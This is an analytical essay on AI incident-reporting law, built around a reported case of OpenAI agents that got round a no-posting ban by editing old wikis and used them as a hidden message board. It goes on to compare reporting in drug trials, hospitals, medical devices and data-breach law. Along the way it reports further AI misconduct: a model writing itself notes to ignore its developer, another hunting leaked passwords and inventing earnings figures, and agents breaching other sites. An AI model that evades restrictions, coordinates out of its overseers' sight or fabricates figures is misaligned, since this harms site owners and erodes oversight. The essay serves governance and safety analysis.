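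The agents' assignments were probably harmless. In a follow-up report of 9 September, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman write that the researchers who found the messages think OpenAI had given the agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. Some older wikis accept edits through non-standard commands, and the agents used these to get around the ban.

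Two outsiders discovered this in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized agents. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and server logs pointed to Microsoft cloud computers, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

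OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company did not say when it had found out. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered the episode *misalignment*, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. OpenAI also rejected the view of Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, that the agents' attempts to tamper with the website were hacking.

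The label mattered because companies have a deadline for reporting a security breach but not for reporting misalignment. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026), OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing misalignment, whether it occurs in training, evaluation or deployment.

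On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the hijacked German wiki. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. He would not say when the Commission received the report, and nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI filed it under, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

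### Whether the incident met the EU definition

Hennis doubts that OpenAI was required to make the report, and a reading of each part of Article 3(49) supports that doubt. Parts (a) and (b) do not apply because, as far as anyone knows, the agents hurt nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure.

Limb (c) covers the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The right most likely to be affected is the site owner's right to property, but it is hard to name an EU obligation that protects this right and that unwanted wiki posts would breach. The Commission's draft guidance also proposes large-scale interference as a test, and posts on a single wiki would fall well short of that.

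Limb (d), serious harm to property or the environment, comes closest to fitting the incident. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, says its operator spent hours cleaning up. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online incident monitor, classes the incident as harm to property and communities. This entry is weak support because software generated the explanation, it does not represent the OECD's official view, and it dates the start of the incident to May 2023.

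By the draft guidance's figure of 5% of the purchase price, a small repair bill could count as serious harm. If a site like this would sell for €500 and the clean-up took ten hours at €30 an hour, the repair would cost €300, or 60% of the site's value, but few people would call that serious harm. The percentage is not decisive, though, and the guidance does not cover general-purpose models.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, observes that a wiki full of agents fits neither the Code's category for security breaches nor its category for serious harm. The five-day deadline may have applied if Olejnik is right about the tampering, though by OpenAI's account it did not.

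### Readings that avoid a report

A company can classify an event as a *research finding* instead of an incident. AI developers regularly publish what they learn about bad behavior in papers and in the documents that accompany new models. Article 3(49) refers to an "incident or malfunctioning" but does not specify when an observed tendency in a model becomes a specific incident. A company can then treat thousands of edits to a stranger's website as another example of a known tendency. OpenAI drew this distinction when it called for standards on sharing misalignment incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models", in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The wiki messages may well have shown a tendency that OpenAI had already described, but a paper about a tendency does not inform an authority or the site's owner that anything has happened.

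Exclusions also let companies stay silent. The deception part of California's definition has an exception for evaluations, and EU law distinguishes between models that are on the market and models that are not. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty because it involved an internal test of an unreleased model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on it. Küsters calls the gap structural, because companies carry out their most demanding tests before release.

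If Küsters is right, the same conduct could be reportable or not depending on whether the model had been released. If two swarms of agents took over the same wiki in the same way, the developer would only have to consider reporting the swarm that ran on a released model. The Next Web noted in September that neither OpenAI nor the Commission had said publicly whether the argument applied to the wiki agents.

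There are two replies to Küsters. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and agents that post on a stranger's site for two months are operating in those conditions. But the phrase more naturally describes a planned trial, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to post anywhere. The second is that Article 55 places its duties on *providers* of the most capable models, and OpenAI is such a provider because of the models it has released. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that OpenAI must therefore report serious incidents involving any of its models. The Next Web takes the narrower view that the duties apply to a model only once it is on the market, while Herbosch considers even the Hugging Face breach reportable.

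OpenAI's filing doesn't resolve this disagreement, since a company can send a report without accepting that it had to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European laws, also complicates it. The framework applies OpenAI's risk processes to models deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. The wiki agents got around a ban on posting, so the second category could cover them even if their model was unreleased. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify the law through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism.

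Because SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", a company can also split an episode into pieces too small to report. After the story broke, investigators found traces of the same swarm on other sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a schoolteacher had set up in 2008 and the link shorteners of two universities. Reuters could not verify every claim, but the investigators it spoke to agreed that the number was above ten. The activity on each site resembled spam, but taken together it shows agents repeatedly evading the same restriction over several months.

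An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report about it. This position is defensible because the agents had different tasks in the two cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, counters that the wiki was important missing information because it showed agents organizing themselves while doing entirely harmless work. Anyone who knew only about the Hugging Face breach could have blamed the behavior on hacking tests, in which developers ask models to carry out attacks.

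A company can *contest causation* when an incident has more than one cause. The EU definition requires that a system "directly or indirectly" led to the harm, and the loss-of-control part of California's definition requires an injury that results from that loss. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. A company could use that argument to classify a model's escape as an ordinary network failure that the model happened to exploit. OpenAI did not do so, and Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, blamed both weak internal controls and capabilities that had grown faster than expected.

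Even the developer's identity can be disputed. The outside investigators matched usernames and strings of text across sites, and traced some activity to a cloud service that many companies use, but only OpenAI's records could prove that the agents belonged to it. OpenAI confirmed this within a day of the first report, but a company that wanted to deny responsibility could have done so.

The last route is to *delay the finding that starts the deadline*. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. An engineer may know every fact about an event before anyone at the company decides that it was a critical safety incident. Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff triage, investigate and remedy a possible incident, and the company analyses whether it meets the legal criteria for a report. If the company determines that it does, staff gather the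 information for the authorities "within the required deadlines". This is a sensible way to handle an emergency, but it lets the company choose when the deadline starts if only the company's determination can start it.

A reporting deadline can shift by weeks depending on which event starts it. A follow-up letter to OpenAI from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, gives three dates from before the Hugging Face breach became public. Agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. A 15-day deadline would have ended on 10 June, 12 July or 20 July, depending on which of these counted as discovery. If the deadline ran from the company's legal classification, the 15 days would not have started by 10 August, when OpenAI told California's Assembly that it could not yet give a classification.

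### Duties that discourage investigation

A company can avoid having to decide whether an event was reportable by not investigating it. Suppose monitoring software flags an odd pattern in the logs. An investigation would cost $10,000 and has a 20% chance of uncovering a reportable incident, which would cost the company $200,000 to report. Without a reporting duty, the company investigates if it expects to gain more than $10,000 from finding and fixing the problem. A duty that applies only to incidents the company knows about adds an expected reporting cost of 20% of $200,000, or $40,000, so the expected gain has to exceed $50,000. The duty would therefore deter the company from an investigation with an expected gain of $30,000, which it would otherwise have carried out.

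A larger fine for withholding known incidents can further discourage companies from investigating. While the fine is small, a company can investigate, fix the fault and not report it, with little risk. Once the fine is large enough to deter withholding, the company has to weigh all the consequences of reporting before it decides whether to investigate.

Duties that depend on a risk assessment have a similar weakness. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often has to investigate an event before it can tell whether California's deception limb applies. This also gives the developer a reason not to investigate, because a team that corrects the fault and moves on will never have to answer the question. OpenAI's promise to update the safety reports it prepares under the EU Code creates the same incentive. The promise applies when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its basis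 for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, and a company that investigates less will have fewer such grounds.

Developers have their own reasons to investigate. Agents that trade answers spoil the tests their developer uses to measure them, so OpenAI would have wanted to know about the wiki even without a law. Developers can also miss incidents unintentionally. Küsters describes how OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' coordination, which preceded the Hugging Face breach, for roughly two months, until unusually heavy traffic caused an outage. Some agents' written reasoning showed that they knew they were breaking the rules, but with millions of runs to check, such signs were too common to be a useful alarm.

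Four people told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false. Mowshowitz writes that the company also excluded the wiki from the material METR and Redwood Research could examine.

Even if the four people are right, the reporting duty may not have been the reason. Lawyers also worry that a plaintiff in a lawsuit might be able to demand the records of an internal investigation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". If he is right, learning more about the wiki would not have created a duty to report under those laws. The EU's reporting duty is more likely to have been a reason. The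 Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, around the time that, according to Reuters, OpenAI officials learned of the wiki.

### Two explanations of OpenAI's silence

On the more favorable account, OpenAI faced an event that did not clearly fit any category. Nobody showed that the agents had stolen anything or caused measurable harm, and Satter and Seetharaman describe the behavior as short of hacking and "in some ways closer to spam". OpenAI said its wider review had so far found nothing comparable to the Hugging Face case in severity or scale. It also filed a report with the Commission that the law may not have required. A company determined to read the definition narrowly would have had no reason to file it unless the story was about to come out anyway.

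Critics object that OpenAI judged its own case and that outsiders had to find the evidence. The Next Web treats this as a failure of detection because no monitoring caught the agents. The employees' visits to the wiki suggest otherwise, as do Reuters' sources, who say OpenAI knew before the researchers published. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI knew even before the Hugging Face breach, since visitors from its internet addresses appeared on the wiki right before all activity there stopped. If so, better monitoring would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI failed to disclose what it already knew.

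OpenAI's dealings with Congress count more heavily against it than its lack of a public statement. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer. Doubt about the meaning of "serious incident" cannot explain a refusal, because the question didn't depend on a legal definition. But a refusal doesn't prove strategic narrowing either. If OpenAI first learned of the wiki in the second half of August, it may have had nothing to tell them when the letter arrived.

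In California, the wiki episode is best described as a scope gap, since nobody was hurt and the state has not treated even the far more serious Hugging Face breach as reportable. Strategic narrowing is possible mainly in the EU, and the filing date, which the Commission knows, would be the best single piece of evidence. A report from early August would mean that OpenAI told the regulator without telling the public. One sent on 5 September would suggest that OpenAI considered the event worth reporting only after Reuters had published. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) says that some members of the European Parliament want the AI Office to "use its new powers" instead of relying on companies to report themselves.

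### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published the framework it had promised on 16 September, together with six accounts of unexpected or concerning behavior (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Under the process Fried and Sabin describe, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve third parties, take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if they disagree with a decision not to publish a case.

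The framework appears to have no minimum level of harm, and OpenAI says it favors transparency even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. The six cases are consistent with this, since none involved a reported injury or a large financial loss. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found such text in 27 summaries of the model's work. In another, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services and made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. The harm-based parts of SB 53's definition would have excluded all six cases, and Küsters's reading of the AI Act would exclude at least the one involving the unreleased model.

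Reviewers use their judgment instead of a threshold, and no law penalises OpenAI for misjudging a case under its own voluntary rules. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. The deadlines also leave it some discretion, particularly if the days are counted from when reviewers assign a case to a track. OpenAI describes the six cases as behavior it observed in the last six months, yet Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, eleven months before publication. If both are right, OpenAI took months to notice some of them.

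An event like the wiki takeover would probably go on the slowest track, because it affected other people's websites. A week after the framework came out, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese revealed that OpenAI had breached an Australian government site in June, and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). The framework allows security and legal obligations to delay publication, so a three-month silence would not necessarily have broken its rules.

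## Evidence from drug, device and hospital reporting

American medicine has figures for both over-reporting and under-reporting, which AI reporting still lacks. Companies testing new drugs send regulators thousands of urgent reports that contain nothing useful, while hospitals and doctors fail to report most of the harm their patients suffer.

### Urgent reports from drug trials

A company that tests an unapproved drug on people in the United States, called the trial's *sponsor*, must send urgent safety reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to the doctors running the trial within 15 days, or within 7 days for a death. The sponsor must report an event this way if it is serious, if it is unexpected (not already listed in the documents describing the drug), and if the sponsor suspects that the drug caused it.

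The causation condition led to over-reporting. Patients in a cancer trial may have heart attacks or infections whichever treatment they receive, so a single case is weak evidence about the drug. Before 2010 the FDA's threshold was not specific, and sponsors often reported large numbers of serious events without enough context, according to *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011).

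The FDA's first attempt at a clearer definition would have made this worse. In 2003 it proposed that sponsors report an event whenever a link to the drug "cannot be ruled out". According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), nearly everyone who commented opposed this wording. They pointed out that nobody can ever completely rule out a link, so sponsors would have to report almost every serious, unexpected event. Sponsors would also have to find out whether each patient was taking the drug or in the comparison group, which would compromise the trial. Three comments supported the proposal as a cautious approach.

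The final rule, in force since March 2011, requires "evidence to suggest a causal relationship" and gives examples. One case is enough if the condition is rare and drugs are known to cause it, as with some severe liver injuries. If an event is common among the trial's patients even without the drug, the sponsor should compare rates across the whole trial and report the event if it is more frequent among those taking the drug. The rule also added a duty to report when a known reaction becomes more frequent than the trial documents predicted. FDA maintained that the rule clarified how certain a sponsor must be about the cause but did not change the standard.

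Five years later, FDA staff counted the urgent reports that the agency's cancer and blood disease office had received from 2006 to 2014 (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016, *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*). The office received an average of 17,686 a year, and the number per drug application rose slightly after the rule. The staff also reviewed a random sample of 160 reports submitted in 2015 and found that only 22, or 14%, were informative.

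The law did not require 122 of the other 138 reports. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) reports that only 38 of the 160 met all three conditions, and that more than half of the sample concerned reactions the drug's documents already listed. The remaining 16 surplus reports met the conditions but described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway.

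With a sample of 160, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 20%. The audit also covered only one year, so it can't show whether precision had improved since 2010. Some of the rise in numbers may have come from the new duties that the rule created. But the rule did not end over-reporting, even though it replaced a vague test with a more specific one and gave examples.

### Why sponsors kept over-reporting

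Mezher reports that Jarow and colleagues named three obstacles: countries had different reporting rules, sponsors worried about liability, and the threshold for reporting a pattern across many patients was unclear.

The first obstacle is that one regulator's clear definition can fail because another's is broader. WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022) is an edited interview with two senior FDA officials, Robert Temple and Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay. Their host said that companies already preparing a report for Europe or Japan tend to send it to the FDA too, because the prevailing view is "better to send than not send". Temple replied that the FDA had specifically told companies not to do this. In the cost model, K is close to zero for a sponsor that has already written the report for another country, so even a very small chance of a penalty justifies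 sending it.

Temple accepted that anxiety was part of the explanation but thought the main reason was that the analysis is difficult, especially for small companies without safety experts. A sponsor has to compare rates across the trial to justify not reporting a heart attack, but can report one without any analysis. Even after comparing rates, a sponsor may be unsure whether the difference is large enough to report, and Temple conceded that the size needed "could be debated". Sponsors had also complained that FDA inspectors took a more conservative view than the officials who wrote the guidance.

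Byatt, Mileham and colleagues report in *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution* that doctors running trials often misclassify events as serious or wrongly attribute them to the drug before their reports reach the sponsor. British trial staff interviewed for *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* described inconsistent practices among sponsors and regulators.

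FDA staff have to read the surplus reports, but Temple was more concerned that sponsors who send everything may never analyse their own data and "might miss something that matters". WCG, which sells software that applies each country's rules, says its customers send 45–55% fewer notifications. That is a sales claim, but it fits the view that many surplus reports come from sponsors that don't sort events by country.

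The FDA has spent 15 years explaining the rule. It issued guidance in 2012, a draft on analysing patterns across patients in 2015, a combined draft in 2021 and the final version in December 2025. The main changes include ways to analyse a trial with less need to reveal who received the drug, and advice for small drug programs and rare diseases (FDA, 2025). These changes address the difficulty Temple described, but the FDA cannot remove the differences between countries by itself. Repeating the 2015 audit would show whether the guidance has helped.

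### Harm that doctors and hospitals do not report

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report bad reactions. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of reactions never reached a reporting system. The median estimate was 94%, and half of the estimates fell between 82% and 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%. The studies used very different methods, so these medians are only a rough guide to recall.

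Such reports can still be useful when recall is low, because a few cases of a rare liver injury can alert a regulator. But low recall makes the totals hard to interpret. *Pituitary-Related Adverse Events and Onset Patterns Caused by Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, a study of Japanese drug reports, explains that nobody can calculate a reaction's frequency from such reports without knowing how many patients took the drug. Reports also tend to increase after a drug's launch and after publicity about a danger.

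The best evidence on hospitals comes from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Its reviewers searched the medical records of randomly chosen patients for harm caused by their care, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured each event. Recall is usually hard to measure because unreported harm is hard to find, but these reviewers could identify harm from the records whether or not anyone had reported it.

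HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* examined patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. It found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured 14% of the harm events. Administrators said that staff had not perceived 61% of all the events as reportable. The other 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. According to Relias Media's *The OIG on incident reporting*, some staff had thought the harm too minor, and some events were not on the hospital's mandatory list.

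Staff had not reported any of the *never events* that the reviewers found, which are errors so serious that they should never happen. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a summary by a government patient-safety site, suggests that confusion about what to report was a likely cause.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018, who had suffered 299 harm events. Hospitals answered the survey for 266 of these events, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) traces what happened to those 266.

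| Harm events in the 2025 study | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by reviewers, with an answer from the hospital | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital's own systems | 94 |
| Captured, and reportable to federal or state authorities | 15 |
| Reported to those authorities as required | 5 |

The headline finding was that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of the events, compared with 86% in the first study. They captured 94 of the 266 events, or 35%, rather than the 51% that this finding seems to imply. The rise from 14% to 35% is still a large improvement, but smaller than the headline suggests.

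HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals often applied narrow definitions of harm. In 46% of the cases that hospitals missed, staff did not consider the event to be patient harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Other events were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness.

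These hospitals were not necessarily hiding anything. A nurse may know that a patient became confused after a new medicine and treat the confusion without regarding it as an incident. Reporting at this point depends on what the nurse considers an incident, which neither a better-worded definition nor a higher fine would change unless the hospital trained its staff.

The law required hospitals to report only 15 of the 94 events they had captured. Hospitals voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79, some of them to accreditation bodies and professional groups. Far more reports were therefore missing because the law did not require them than because hospitals broke the law.

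Hospitals reported only 5 of the 15 events they should have reported. The unreported events included two that contributed to a patient's death and two that caused permanent harm. In one case, staff did not report a bowel infection because they believed the patient had it on arrival, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Classifying an infection this way could also make a hospital's infection figures look better, and a single case can't show whether the mistake was honest.

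With only fifteen events, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The inspector general also counted "don't know" as not reported. However, the earlier study also found low reporting. It identified 35 events that state rules required hospitals to report, but hospitals had reported only 3 events of any kind to the states. The main cause at that time was that hospitals had not identified the events, according to Relias Media's *Few adverse events reported to state systems*.

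Even familiar and clear kinds of harm can go unreported. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. Hospitals also don't always act on the events they capture. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 48 events with enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

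In 2012 the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) asked two federal health agencies to give hospitals a list of potentially reportable events, and both agreed. In 2025 it asked the same agencies to align the definitions of harm that hospitals use. They agreed again, but OIG's tracker still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

### Device malfunctions that hurt nobody

American law on medical devices includes a risk-based reporting rule that AI laws could borrow. Under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence in that device or a similar one would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. For example, a manufacturer would probably have to report an infusion pump's failure to sound its alarm, even if the patient was safe because a nurse happened to be watching.

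The test concerns what would happen if the failure recurred, which is easier to judge than SB 53's test of increased catastrophic risk. Engineers know what the pump does and can work out what might happen to a patient with no nurse nearby. They still have to decide what "likely" means. A common malfunction can also produce many nearly identical reports.

The FDA has responded with summary reporting, which since 2018 has let manufacturers of many devices combine malfunctions of the same kind in the same model into one quarterly report. They must still report deaths, serious injuries and new types of malfunction individually. Arnold and Llerena's proposal for periodic AI reports would work in much the same way.

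Under an earlier version of the program, the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries that it did not put in its public database. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into an unpublished one. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were. The problem was access rather than recall, because manufacturers had reported the malfunctions but the people who used the devices could not see the reports. The FDA ended that program in 2019 and released its data.

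### Estimating events that nobody reported

The inspector general could measure recall because it had access to patients' records. An authority without those records can estimate recall by comparing two incomplete lists. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and biologists use it to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

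Suppose an AI authority has received 40 reports, an independent database lists 60 events that meet the same definition, and 12 events appear in both. The authority received reports of 12 of the database's 60 events, or 20%. If the database is a fair sample of all events, the authority's 40 reports are also about 20% of the total, so the total is about 200. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ events on the two lists and *m* on both,

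N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200.

The lists contain 88 different events between them, which leaves about 112 that nobody recorded.

The result is imprecise because it depends on only 12 matches. A standard correction for small numbers gives a total of 191, with a 95% range of roughly 117 to 265. Recall could then be between 15% and 34%. If the authority has received no reports, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no estimate.

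Someone also has to recognise when two entries describe the same event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's incident monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general news stories. The monitor groups articles published within four days of one another, so later coverage of an incident can appear as a new incident. California will anonymise the summaries it publishes under SB 53, so only officials with access to the original reports could match duplicates.

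### Why the two lists are not independent

The formula assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on the second. AI incidents probably violate this assumption. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database:

1. *Detection:* the harm occurs and somebody could detect it.
2. *Attribution:* somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
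3. *Recording:* somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. *Disclosure:* the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. *Capture:* the database picks up the report.
6. *Scope:* the event fits the database's definition.

Losses compound across the stages, so if 80% of incidents passed each of the six, only 26% would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim who talks to the press is much more likely to pass them all than harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

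The first three stages also affect official reports. If nobody connects a refused loan with a faulty model, the developer will not report it and no journalist will write about it. Suppose the 200 events in the example are all dramatic, and another 300 quiet events never reach either list. The two lists would still contain 40 and 60 events, with 12 on both, and the formula would still give 200. The true total would be 500, so the recall of the 40-event list would be 8% instead of 20%.

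The estimate can also fall because incidents on one list get added to the other. If the database found 54 events independently, 6 of which the authority already had, the estimate would be 40 × 54 / 6 = 360. If its editors then added 6 more after companies announced incidents they had reported to the authority, the database would have 60 events, 12 of them shared, and the estimate would fall to 200 although nothing else had changed.

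Dependence between the lists can also make the formula overstate the total. If companies report confidentially and then persuade victims not to go public, fewer events will appear on both lists. But the cost model predicts that companies mostly report events that were likely to come out anyway, which would make the overlap too large and lead the authority to overestimate its recall.

A third list can help analysts measure some of this dependence if it comes from different sources. The two best-known public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, rely mainly on news stories and probably share many of them, so together they are close to a single list. Researchers' own searches for rogue agents, or a random sample of user complaints, would add more information, but analysts would still miss events that none of the lists can capture.

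### What carries over to AI

The drug evidence is most relevant to companies that report under several laws. A medical AI provider that must report a failure in Europe under a broad definition could send the same report to every other authority with little extra work, as drug sponsors do. The causation test in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused the incident, is narrower than the wording the FDA abandoned. But companies could apply it almost as broadly if ruling out a link takes more work than filing a report.

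The hospital evidence applies to any company whose staff see incidents before its lawyers do. An engineer who notices an agent using a password it was not given may fix the permissions without reporting the event, just as a nurse may treat a side effect without reporting it. Engineers will not report such events under a definition written for lawyers unless somebody translates it into examples they recognise.

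Other features of medicine have no close equivalent in AI. Reviewers found hundreds of harm events in the records of 770 patients because about a quarter of patients suffer harm. If one agent run in 100,000 contained a serious incident, a random sample of 10,000 runs would probably contain none, and reviewers would have to search for suspicious patterns instead. The United States also has enough hospitals for a sample to represent the country, whereas there are so few frontier AI developers that one company's policy change could double or halve the number of reports.

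Drugs are also better understood than AI models. A sponsor can leave out reactions that the drug's documents already list, and doing so would have removed more than half of the reports in the 2015 audit. The same exemption for AI would let developers leave out an incident by arguing that it is only another example of a known tendency. OpenAI might not have had to report the takeover of the German wiki under such a rule. The FDA does require sponsors to report known reactions that become more frequent. A similar requirement for AI would limit this problem, but only if developers measured how often each kind of behavior occurred.

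Medicine also has established categories of harm. Hospitals can test for an infection, and federal criteria specify when it counts as hospital-caused. But hospitals in the 2025 study reported only four of the nine infections that met those criteria. "Loss of control" has no laboratory test and no agreed criteria, so AI developers will probably disagree more often about what they have seen.

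## Evidence from breach notification laws

A company that has lost customers' data is in much the same position as an AI developer after an incident. Both usually know about the problem before outsiders do, their own mistakes may have contributed to it, and reporting it can lead to an investigation and lawsuits. Breach notification laws also vary widely in what companies must report, which allows some comparison of broad and narrow definitions.

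| Law | Reportable event | Who receives the notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR (2018) | Any personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | National data protection authority | 72 hours |
| US state laws (from 2003) | Unauthorized access to personal data, or its acquisition; many states excuse notice if harm is unlikely | The people affected, and often a state official | Varies |
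| US securities rule (2023) | A cyber incident that is material to investors | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |
| UK network security rules (2018) | An incident with a significant impact on the continuity of an essential service | The regulator for the sector | 72 hours |

Breach notification laws serve different recipients. A customer may need to change a password, while an investor cares about the share price, so a breach that is trivial under one law can be important under another.

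### The EU's broad duty

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, treats almost any accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data as a breach. An email sent to the wrong customer can count. The organization must notify its data protection authority unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people, so the wording favors reporting when the risk is unclear.

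UK officials noticed over-reporting within months of the GDPR taking effect. In September 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, then the UK's deputy information commissioner, said his office's breach line was getting about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after a discussion that the breach did not need to be reported. He said some organizations over-reported to manage a perceived risk, and others because they thought they had to report everything. Lower fines would reduce over-reporting only in the first group, but a short phone call could help both.

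European authorities received an average of 443 data breach notifications a day in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 162,000 in all, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). That was 22% more than the year before. The law firm describes the authorities as "inundated" and keen to focus on serious incidents.

Many of the survey's figures are projections from part of a year's data. Its Dutch figure of 39,773 is about 10% below the more than 44,000 that the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later reported for 2025. Its Spanish figure is about 10% above the official count of 2,765 in apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025* (2026).

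The Dutch authority says the volume of notifications forces it to concentrate on the breaches that pose the greatest risks to victims. Spain's authority referred only 11 of its 2,765 notifications, or 0.4%, for further investigation. It chose those cases for signs of negligence, according to apd.cat's *2,765 data breach notifications in 2025*, so the percentage does not measure precision. A ransomware attack on a hospital, for example, would be worth knowing about even if nobody had been negligent.

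### The same wording in different countries

Organizations in some countries report far more often than those in others, even though the definition is the same. The table uses figures from the DLA Piper survey for years ending in late January.

| Country | Notifications, 2024–25 | Notifications, 2025–26 | Change | Per 100,000 people, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 33,471 | 39,773 | +19% | 223.8 |
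| Denmark | 7,165 | 9,982 | +39% | 167.1 |
| Finland | 7,719 | 7,453 | −3% | 132.5 |
| Poland | 14,286 | 19,065 | +33% | 49.3 |
| Germany | 27,829 | 34,467 | +24% | 41.0 |
| Spain | 2,989 | 3,033 | +1% | 6.4 |
| Italy | 2,400 | 2,465 | +3% | 4.0 |

Organizations in the Netherlands report 55 times as many breaches per resident as those in Italy. Even if the Netherlands had five times as many breaches per resident, its organizations would still be reporting 11 times as large a share of them.

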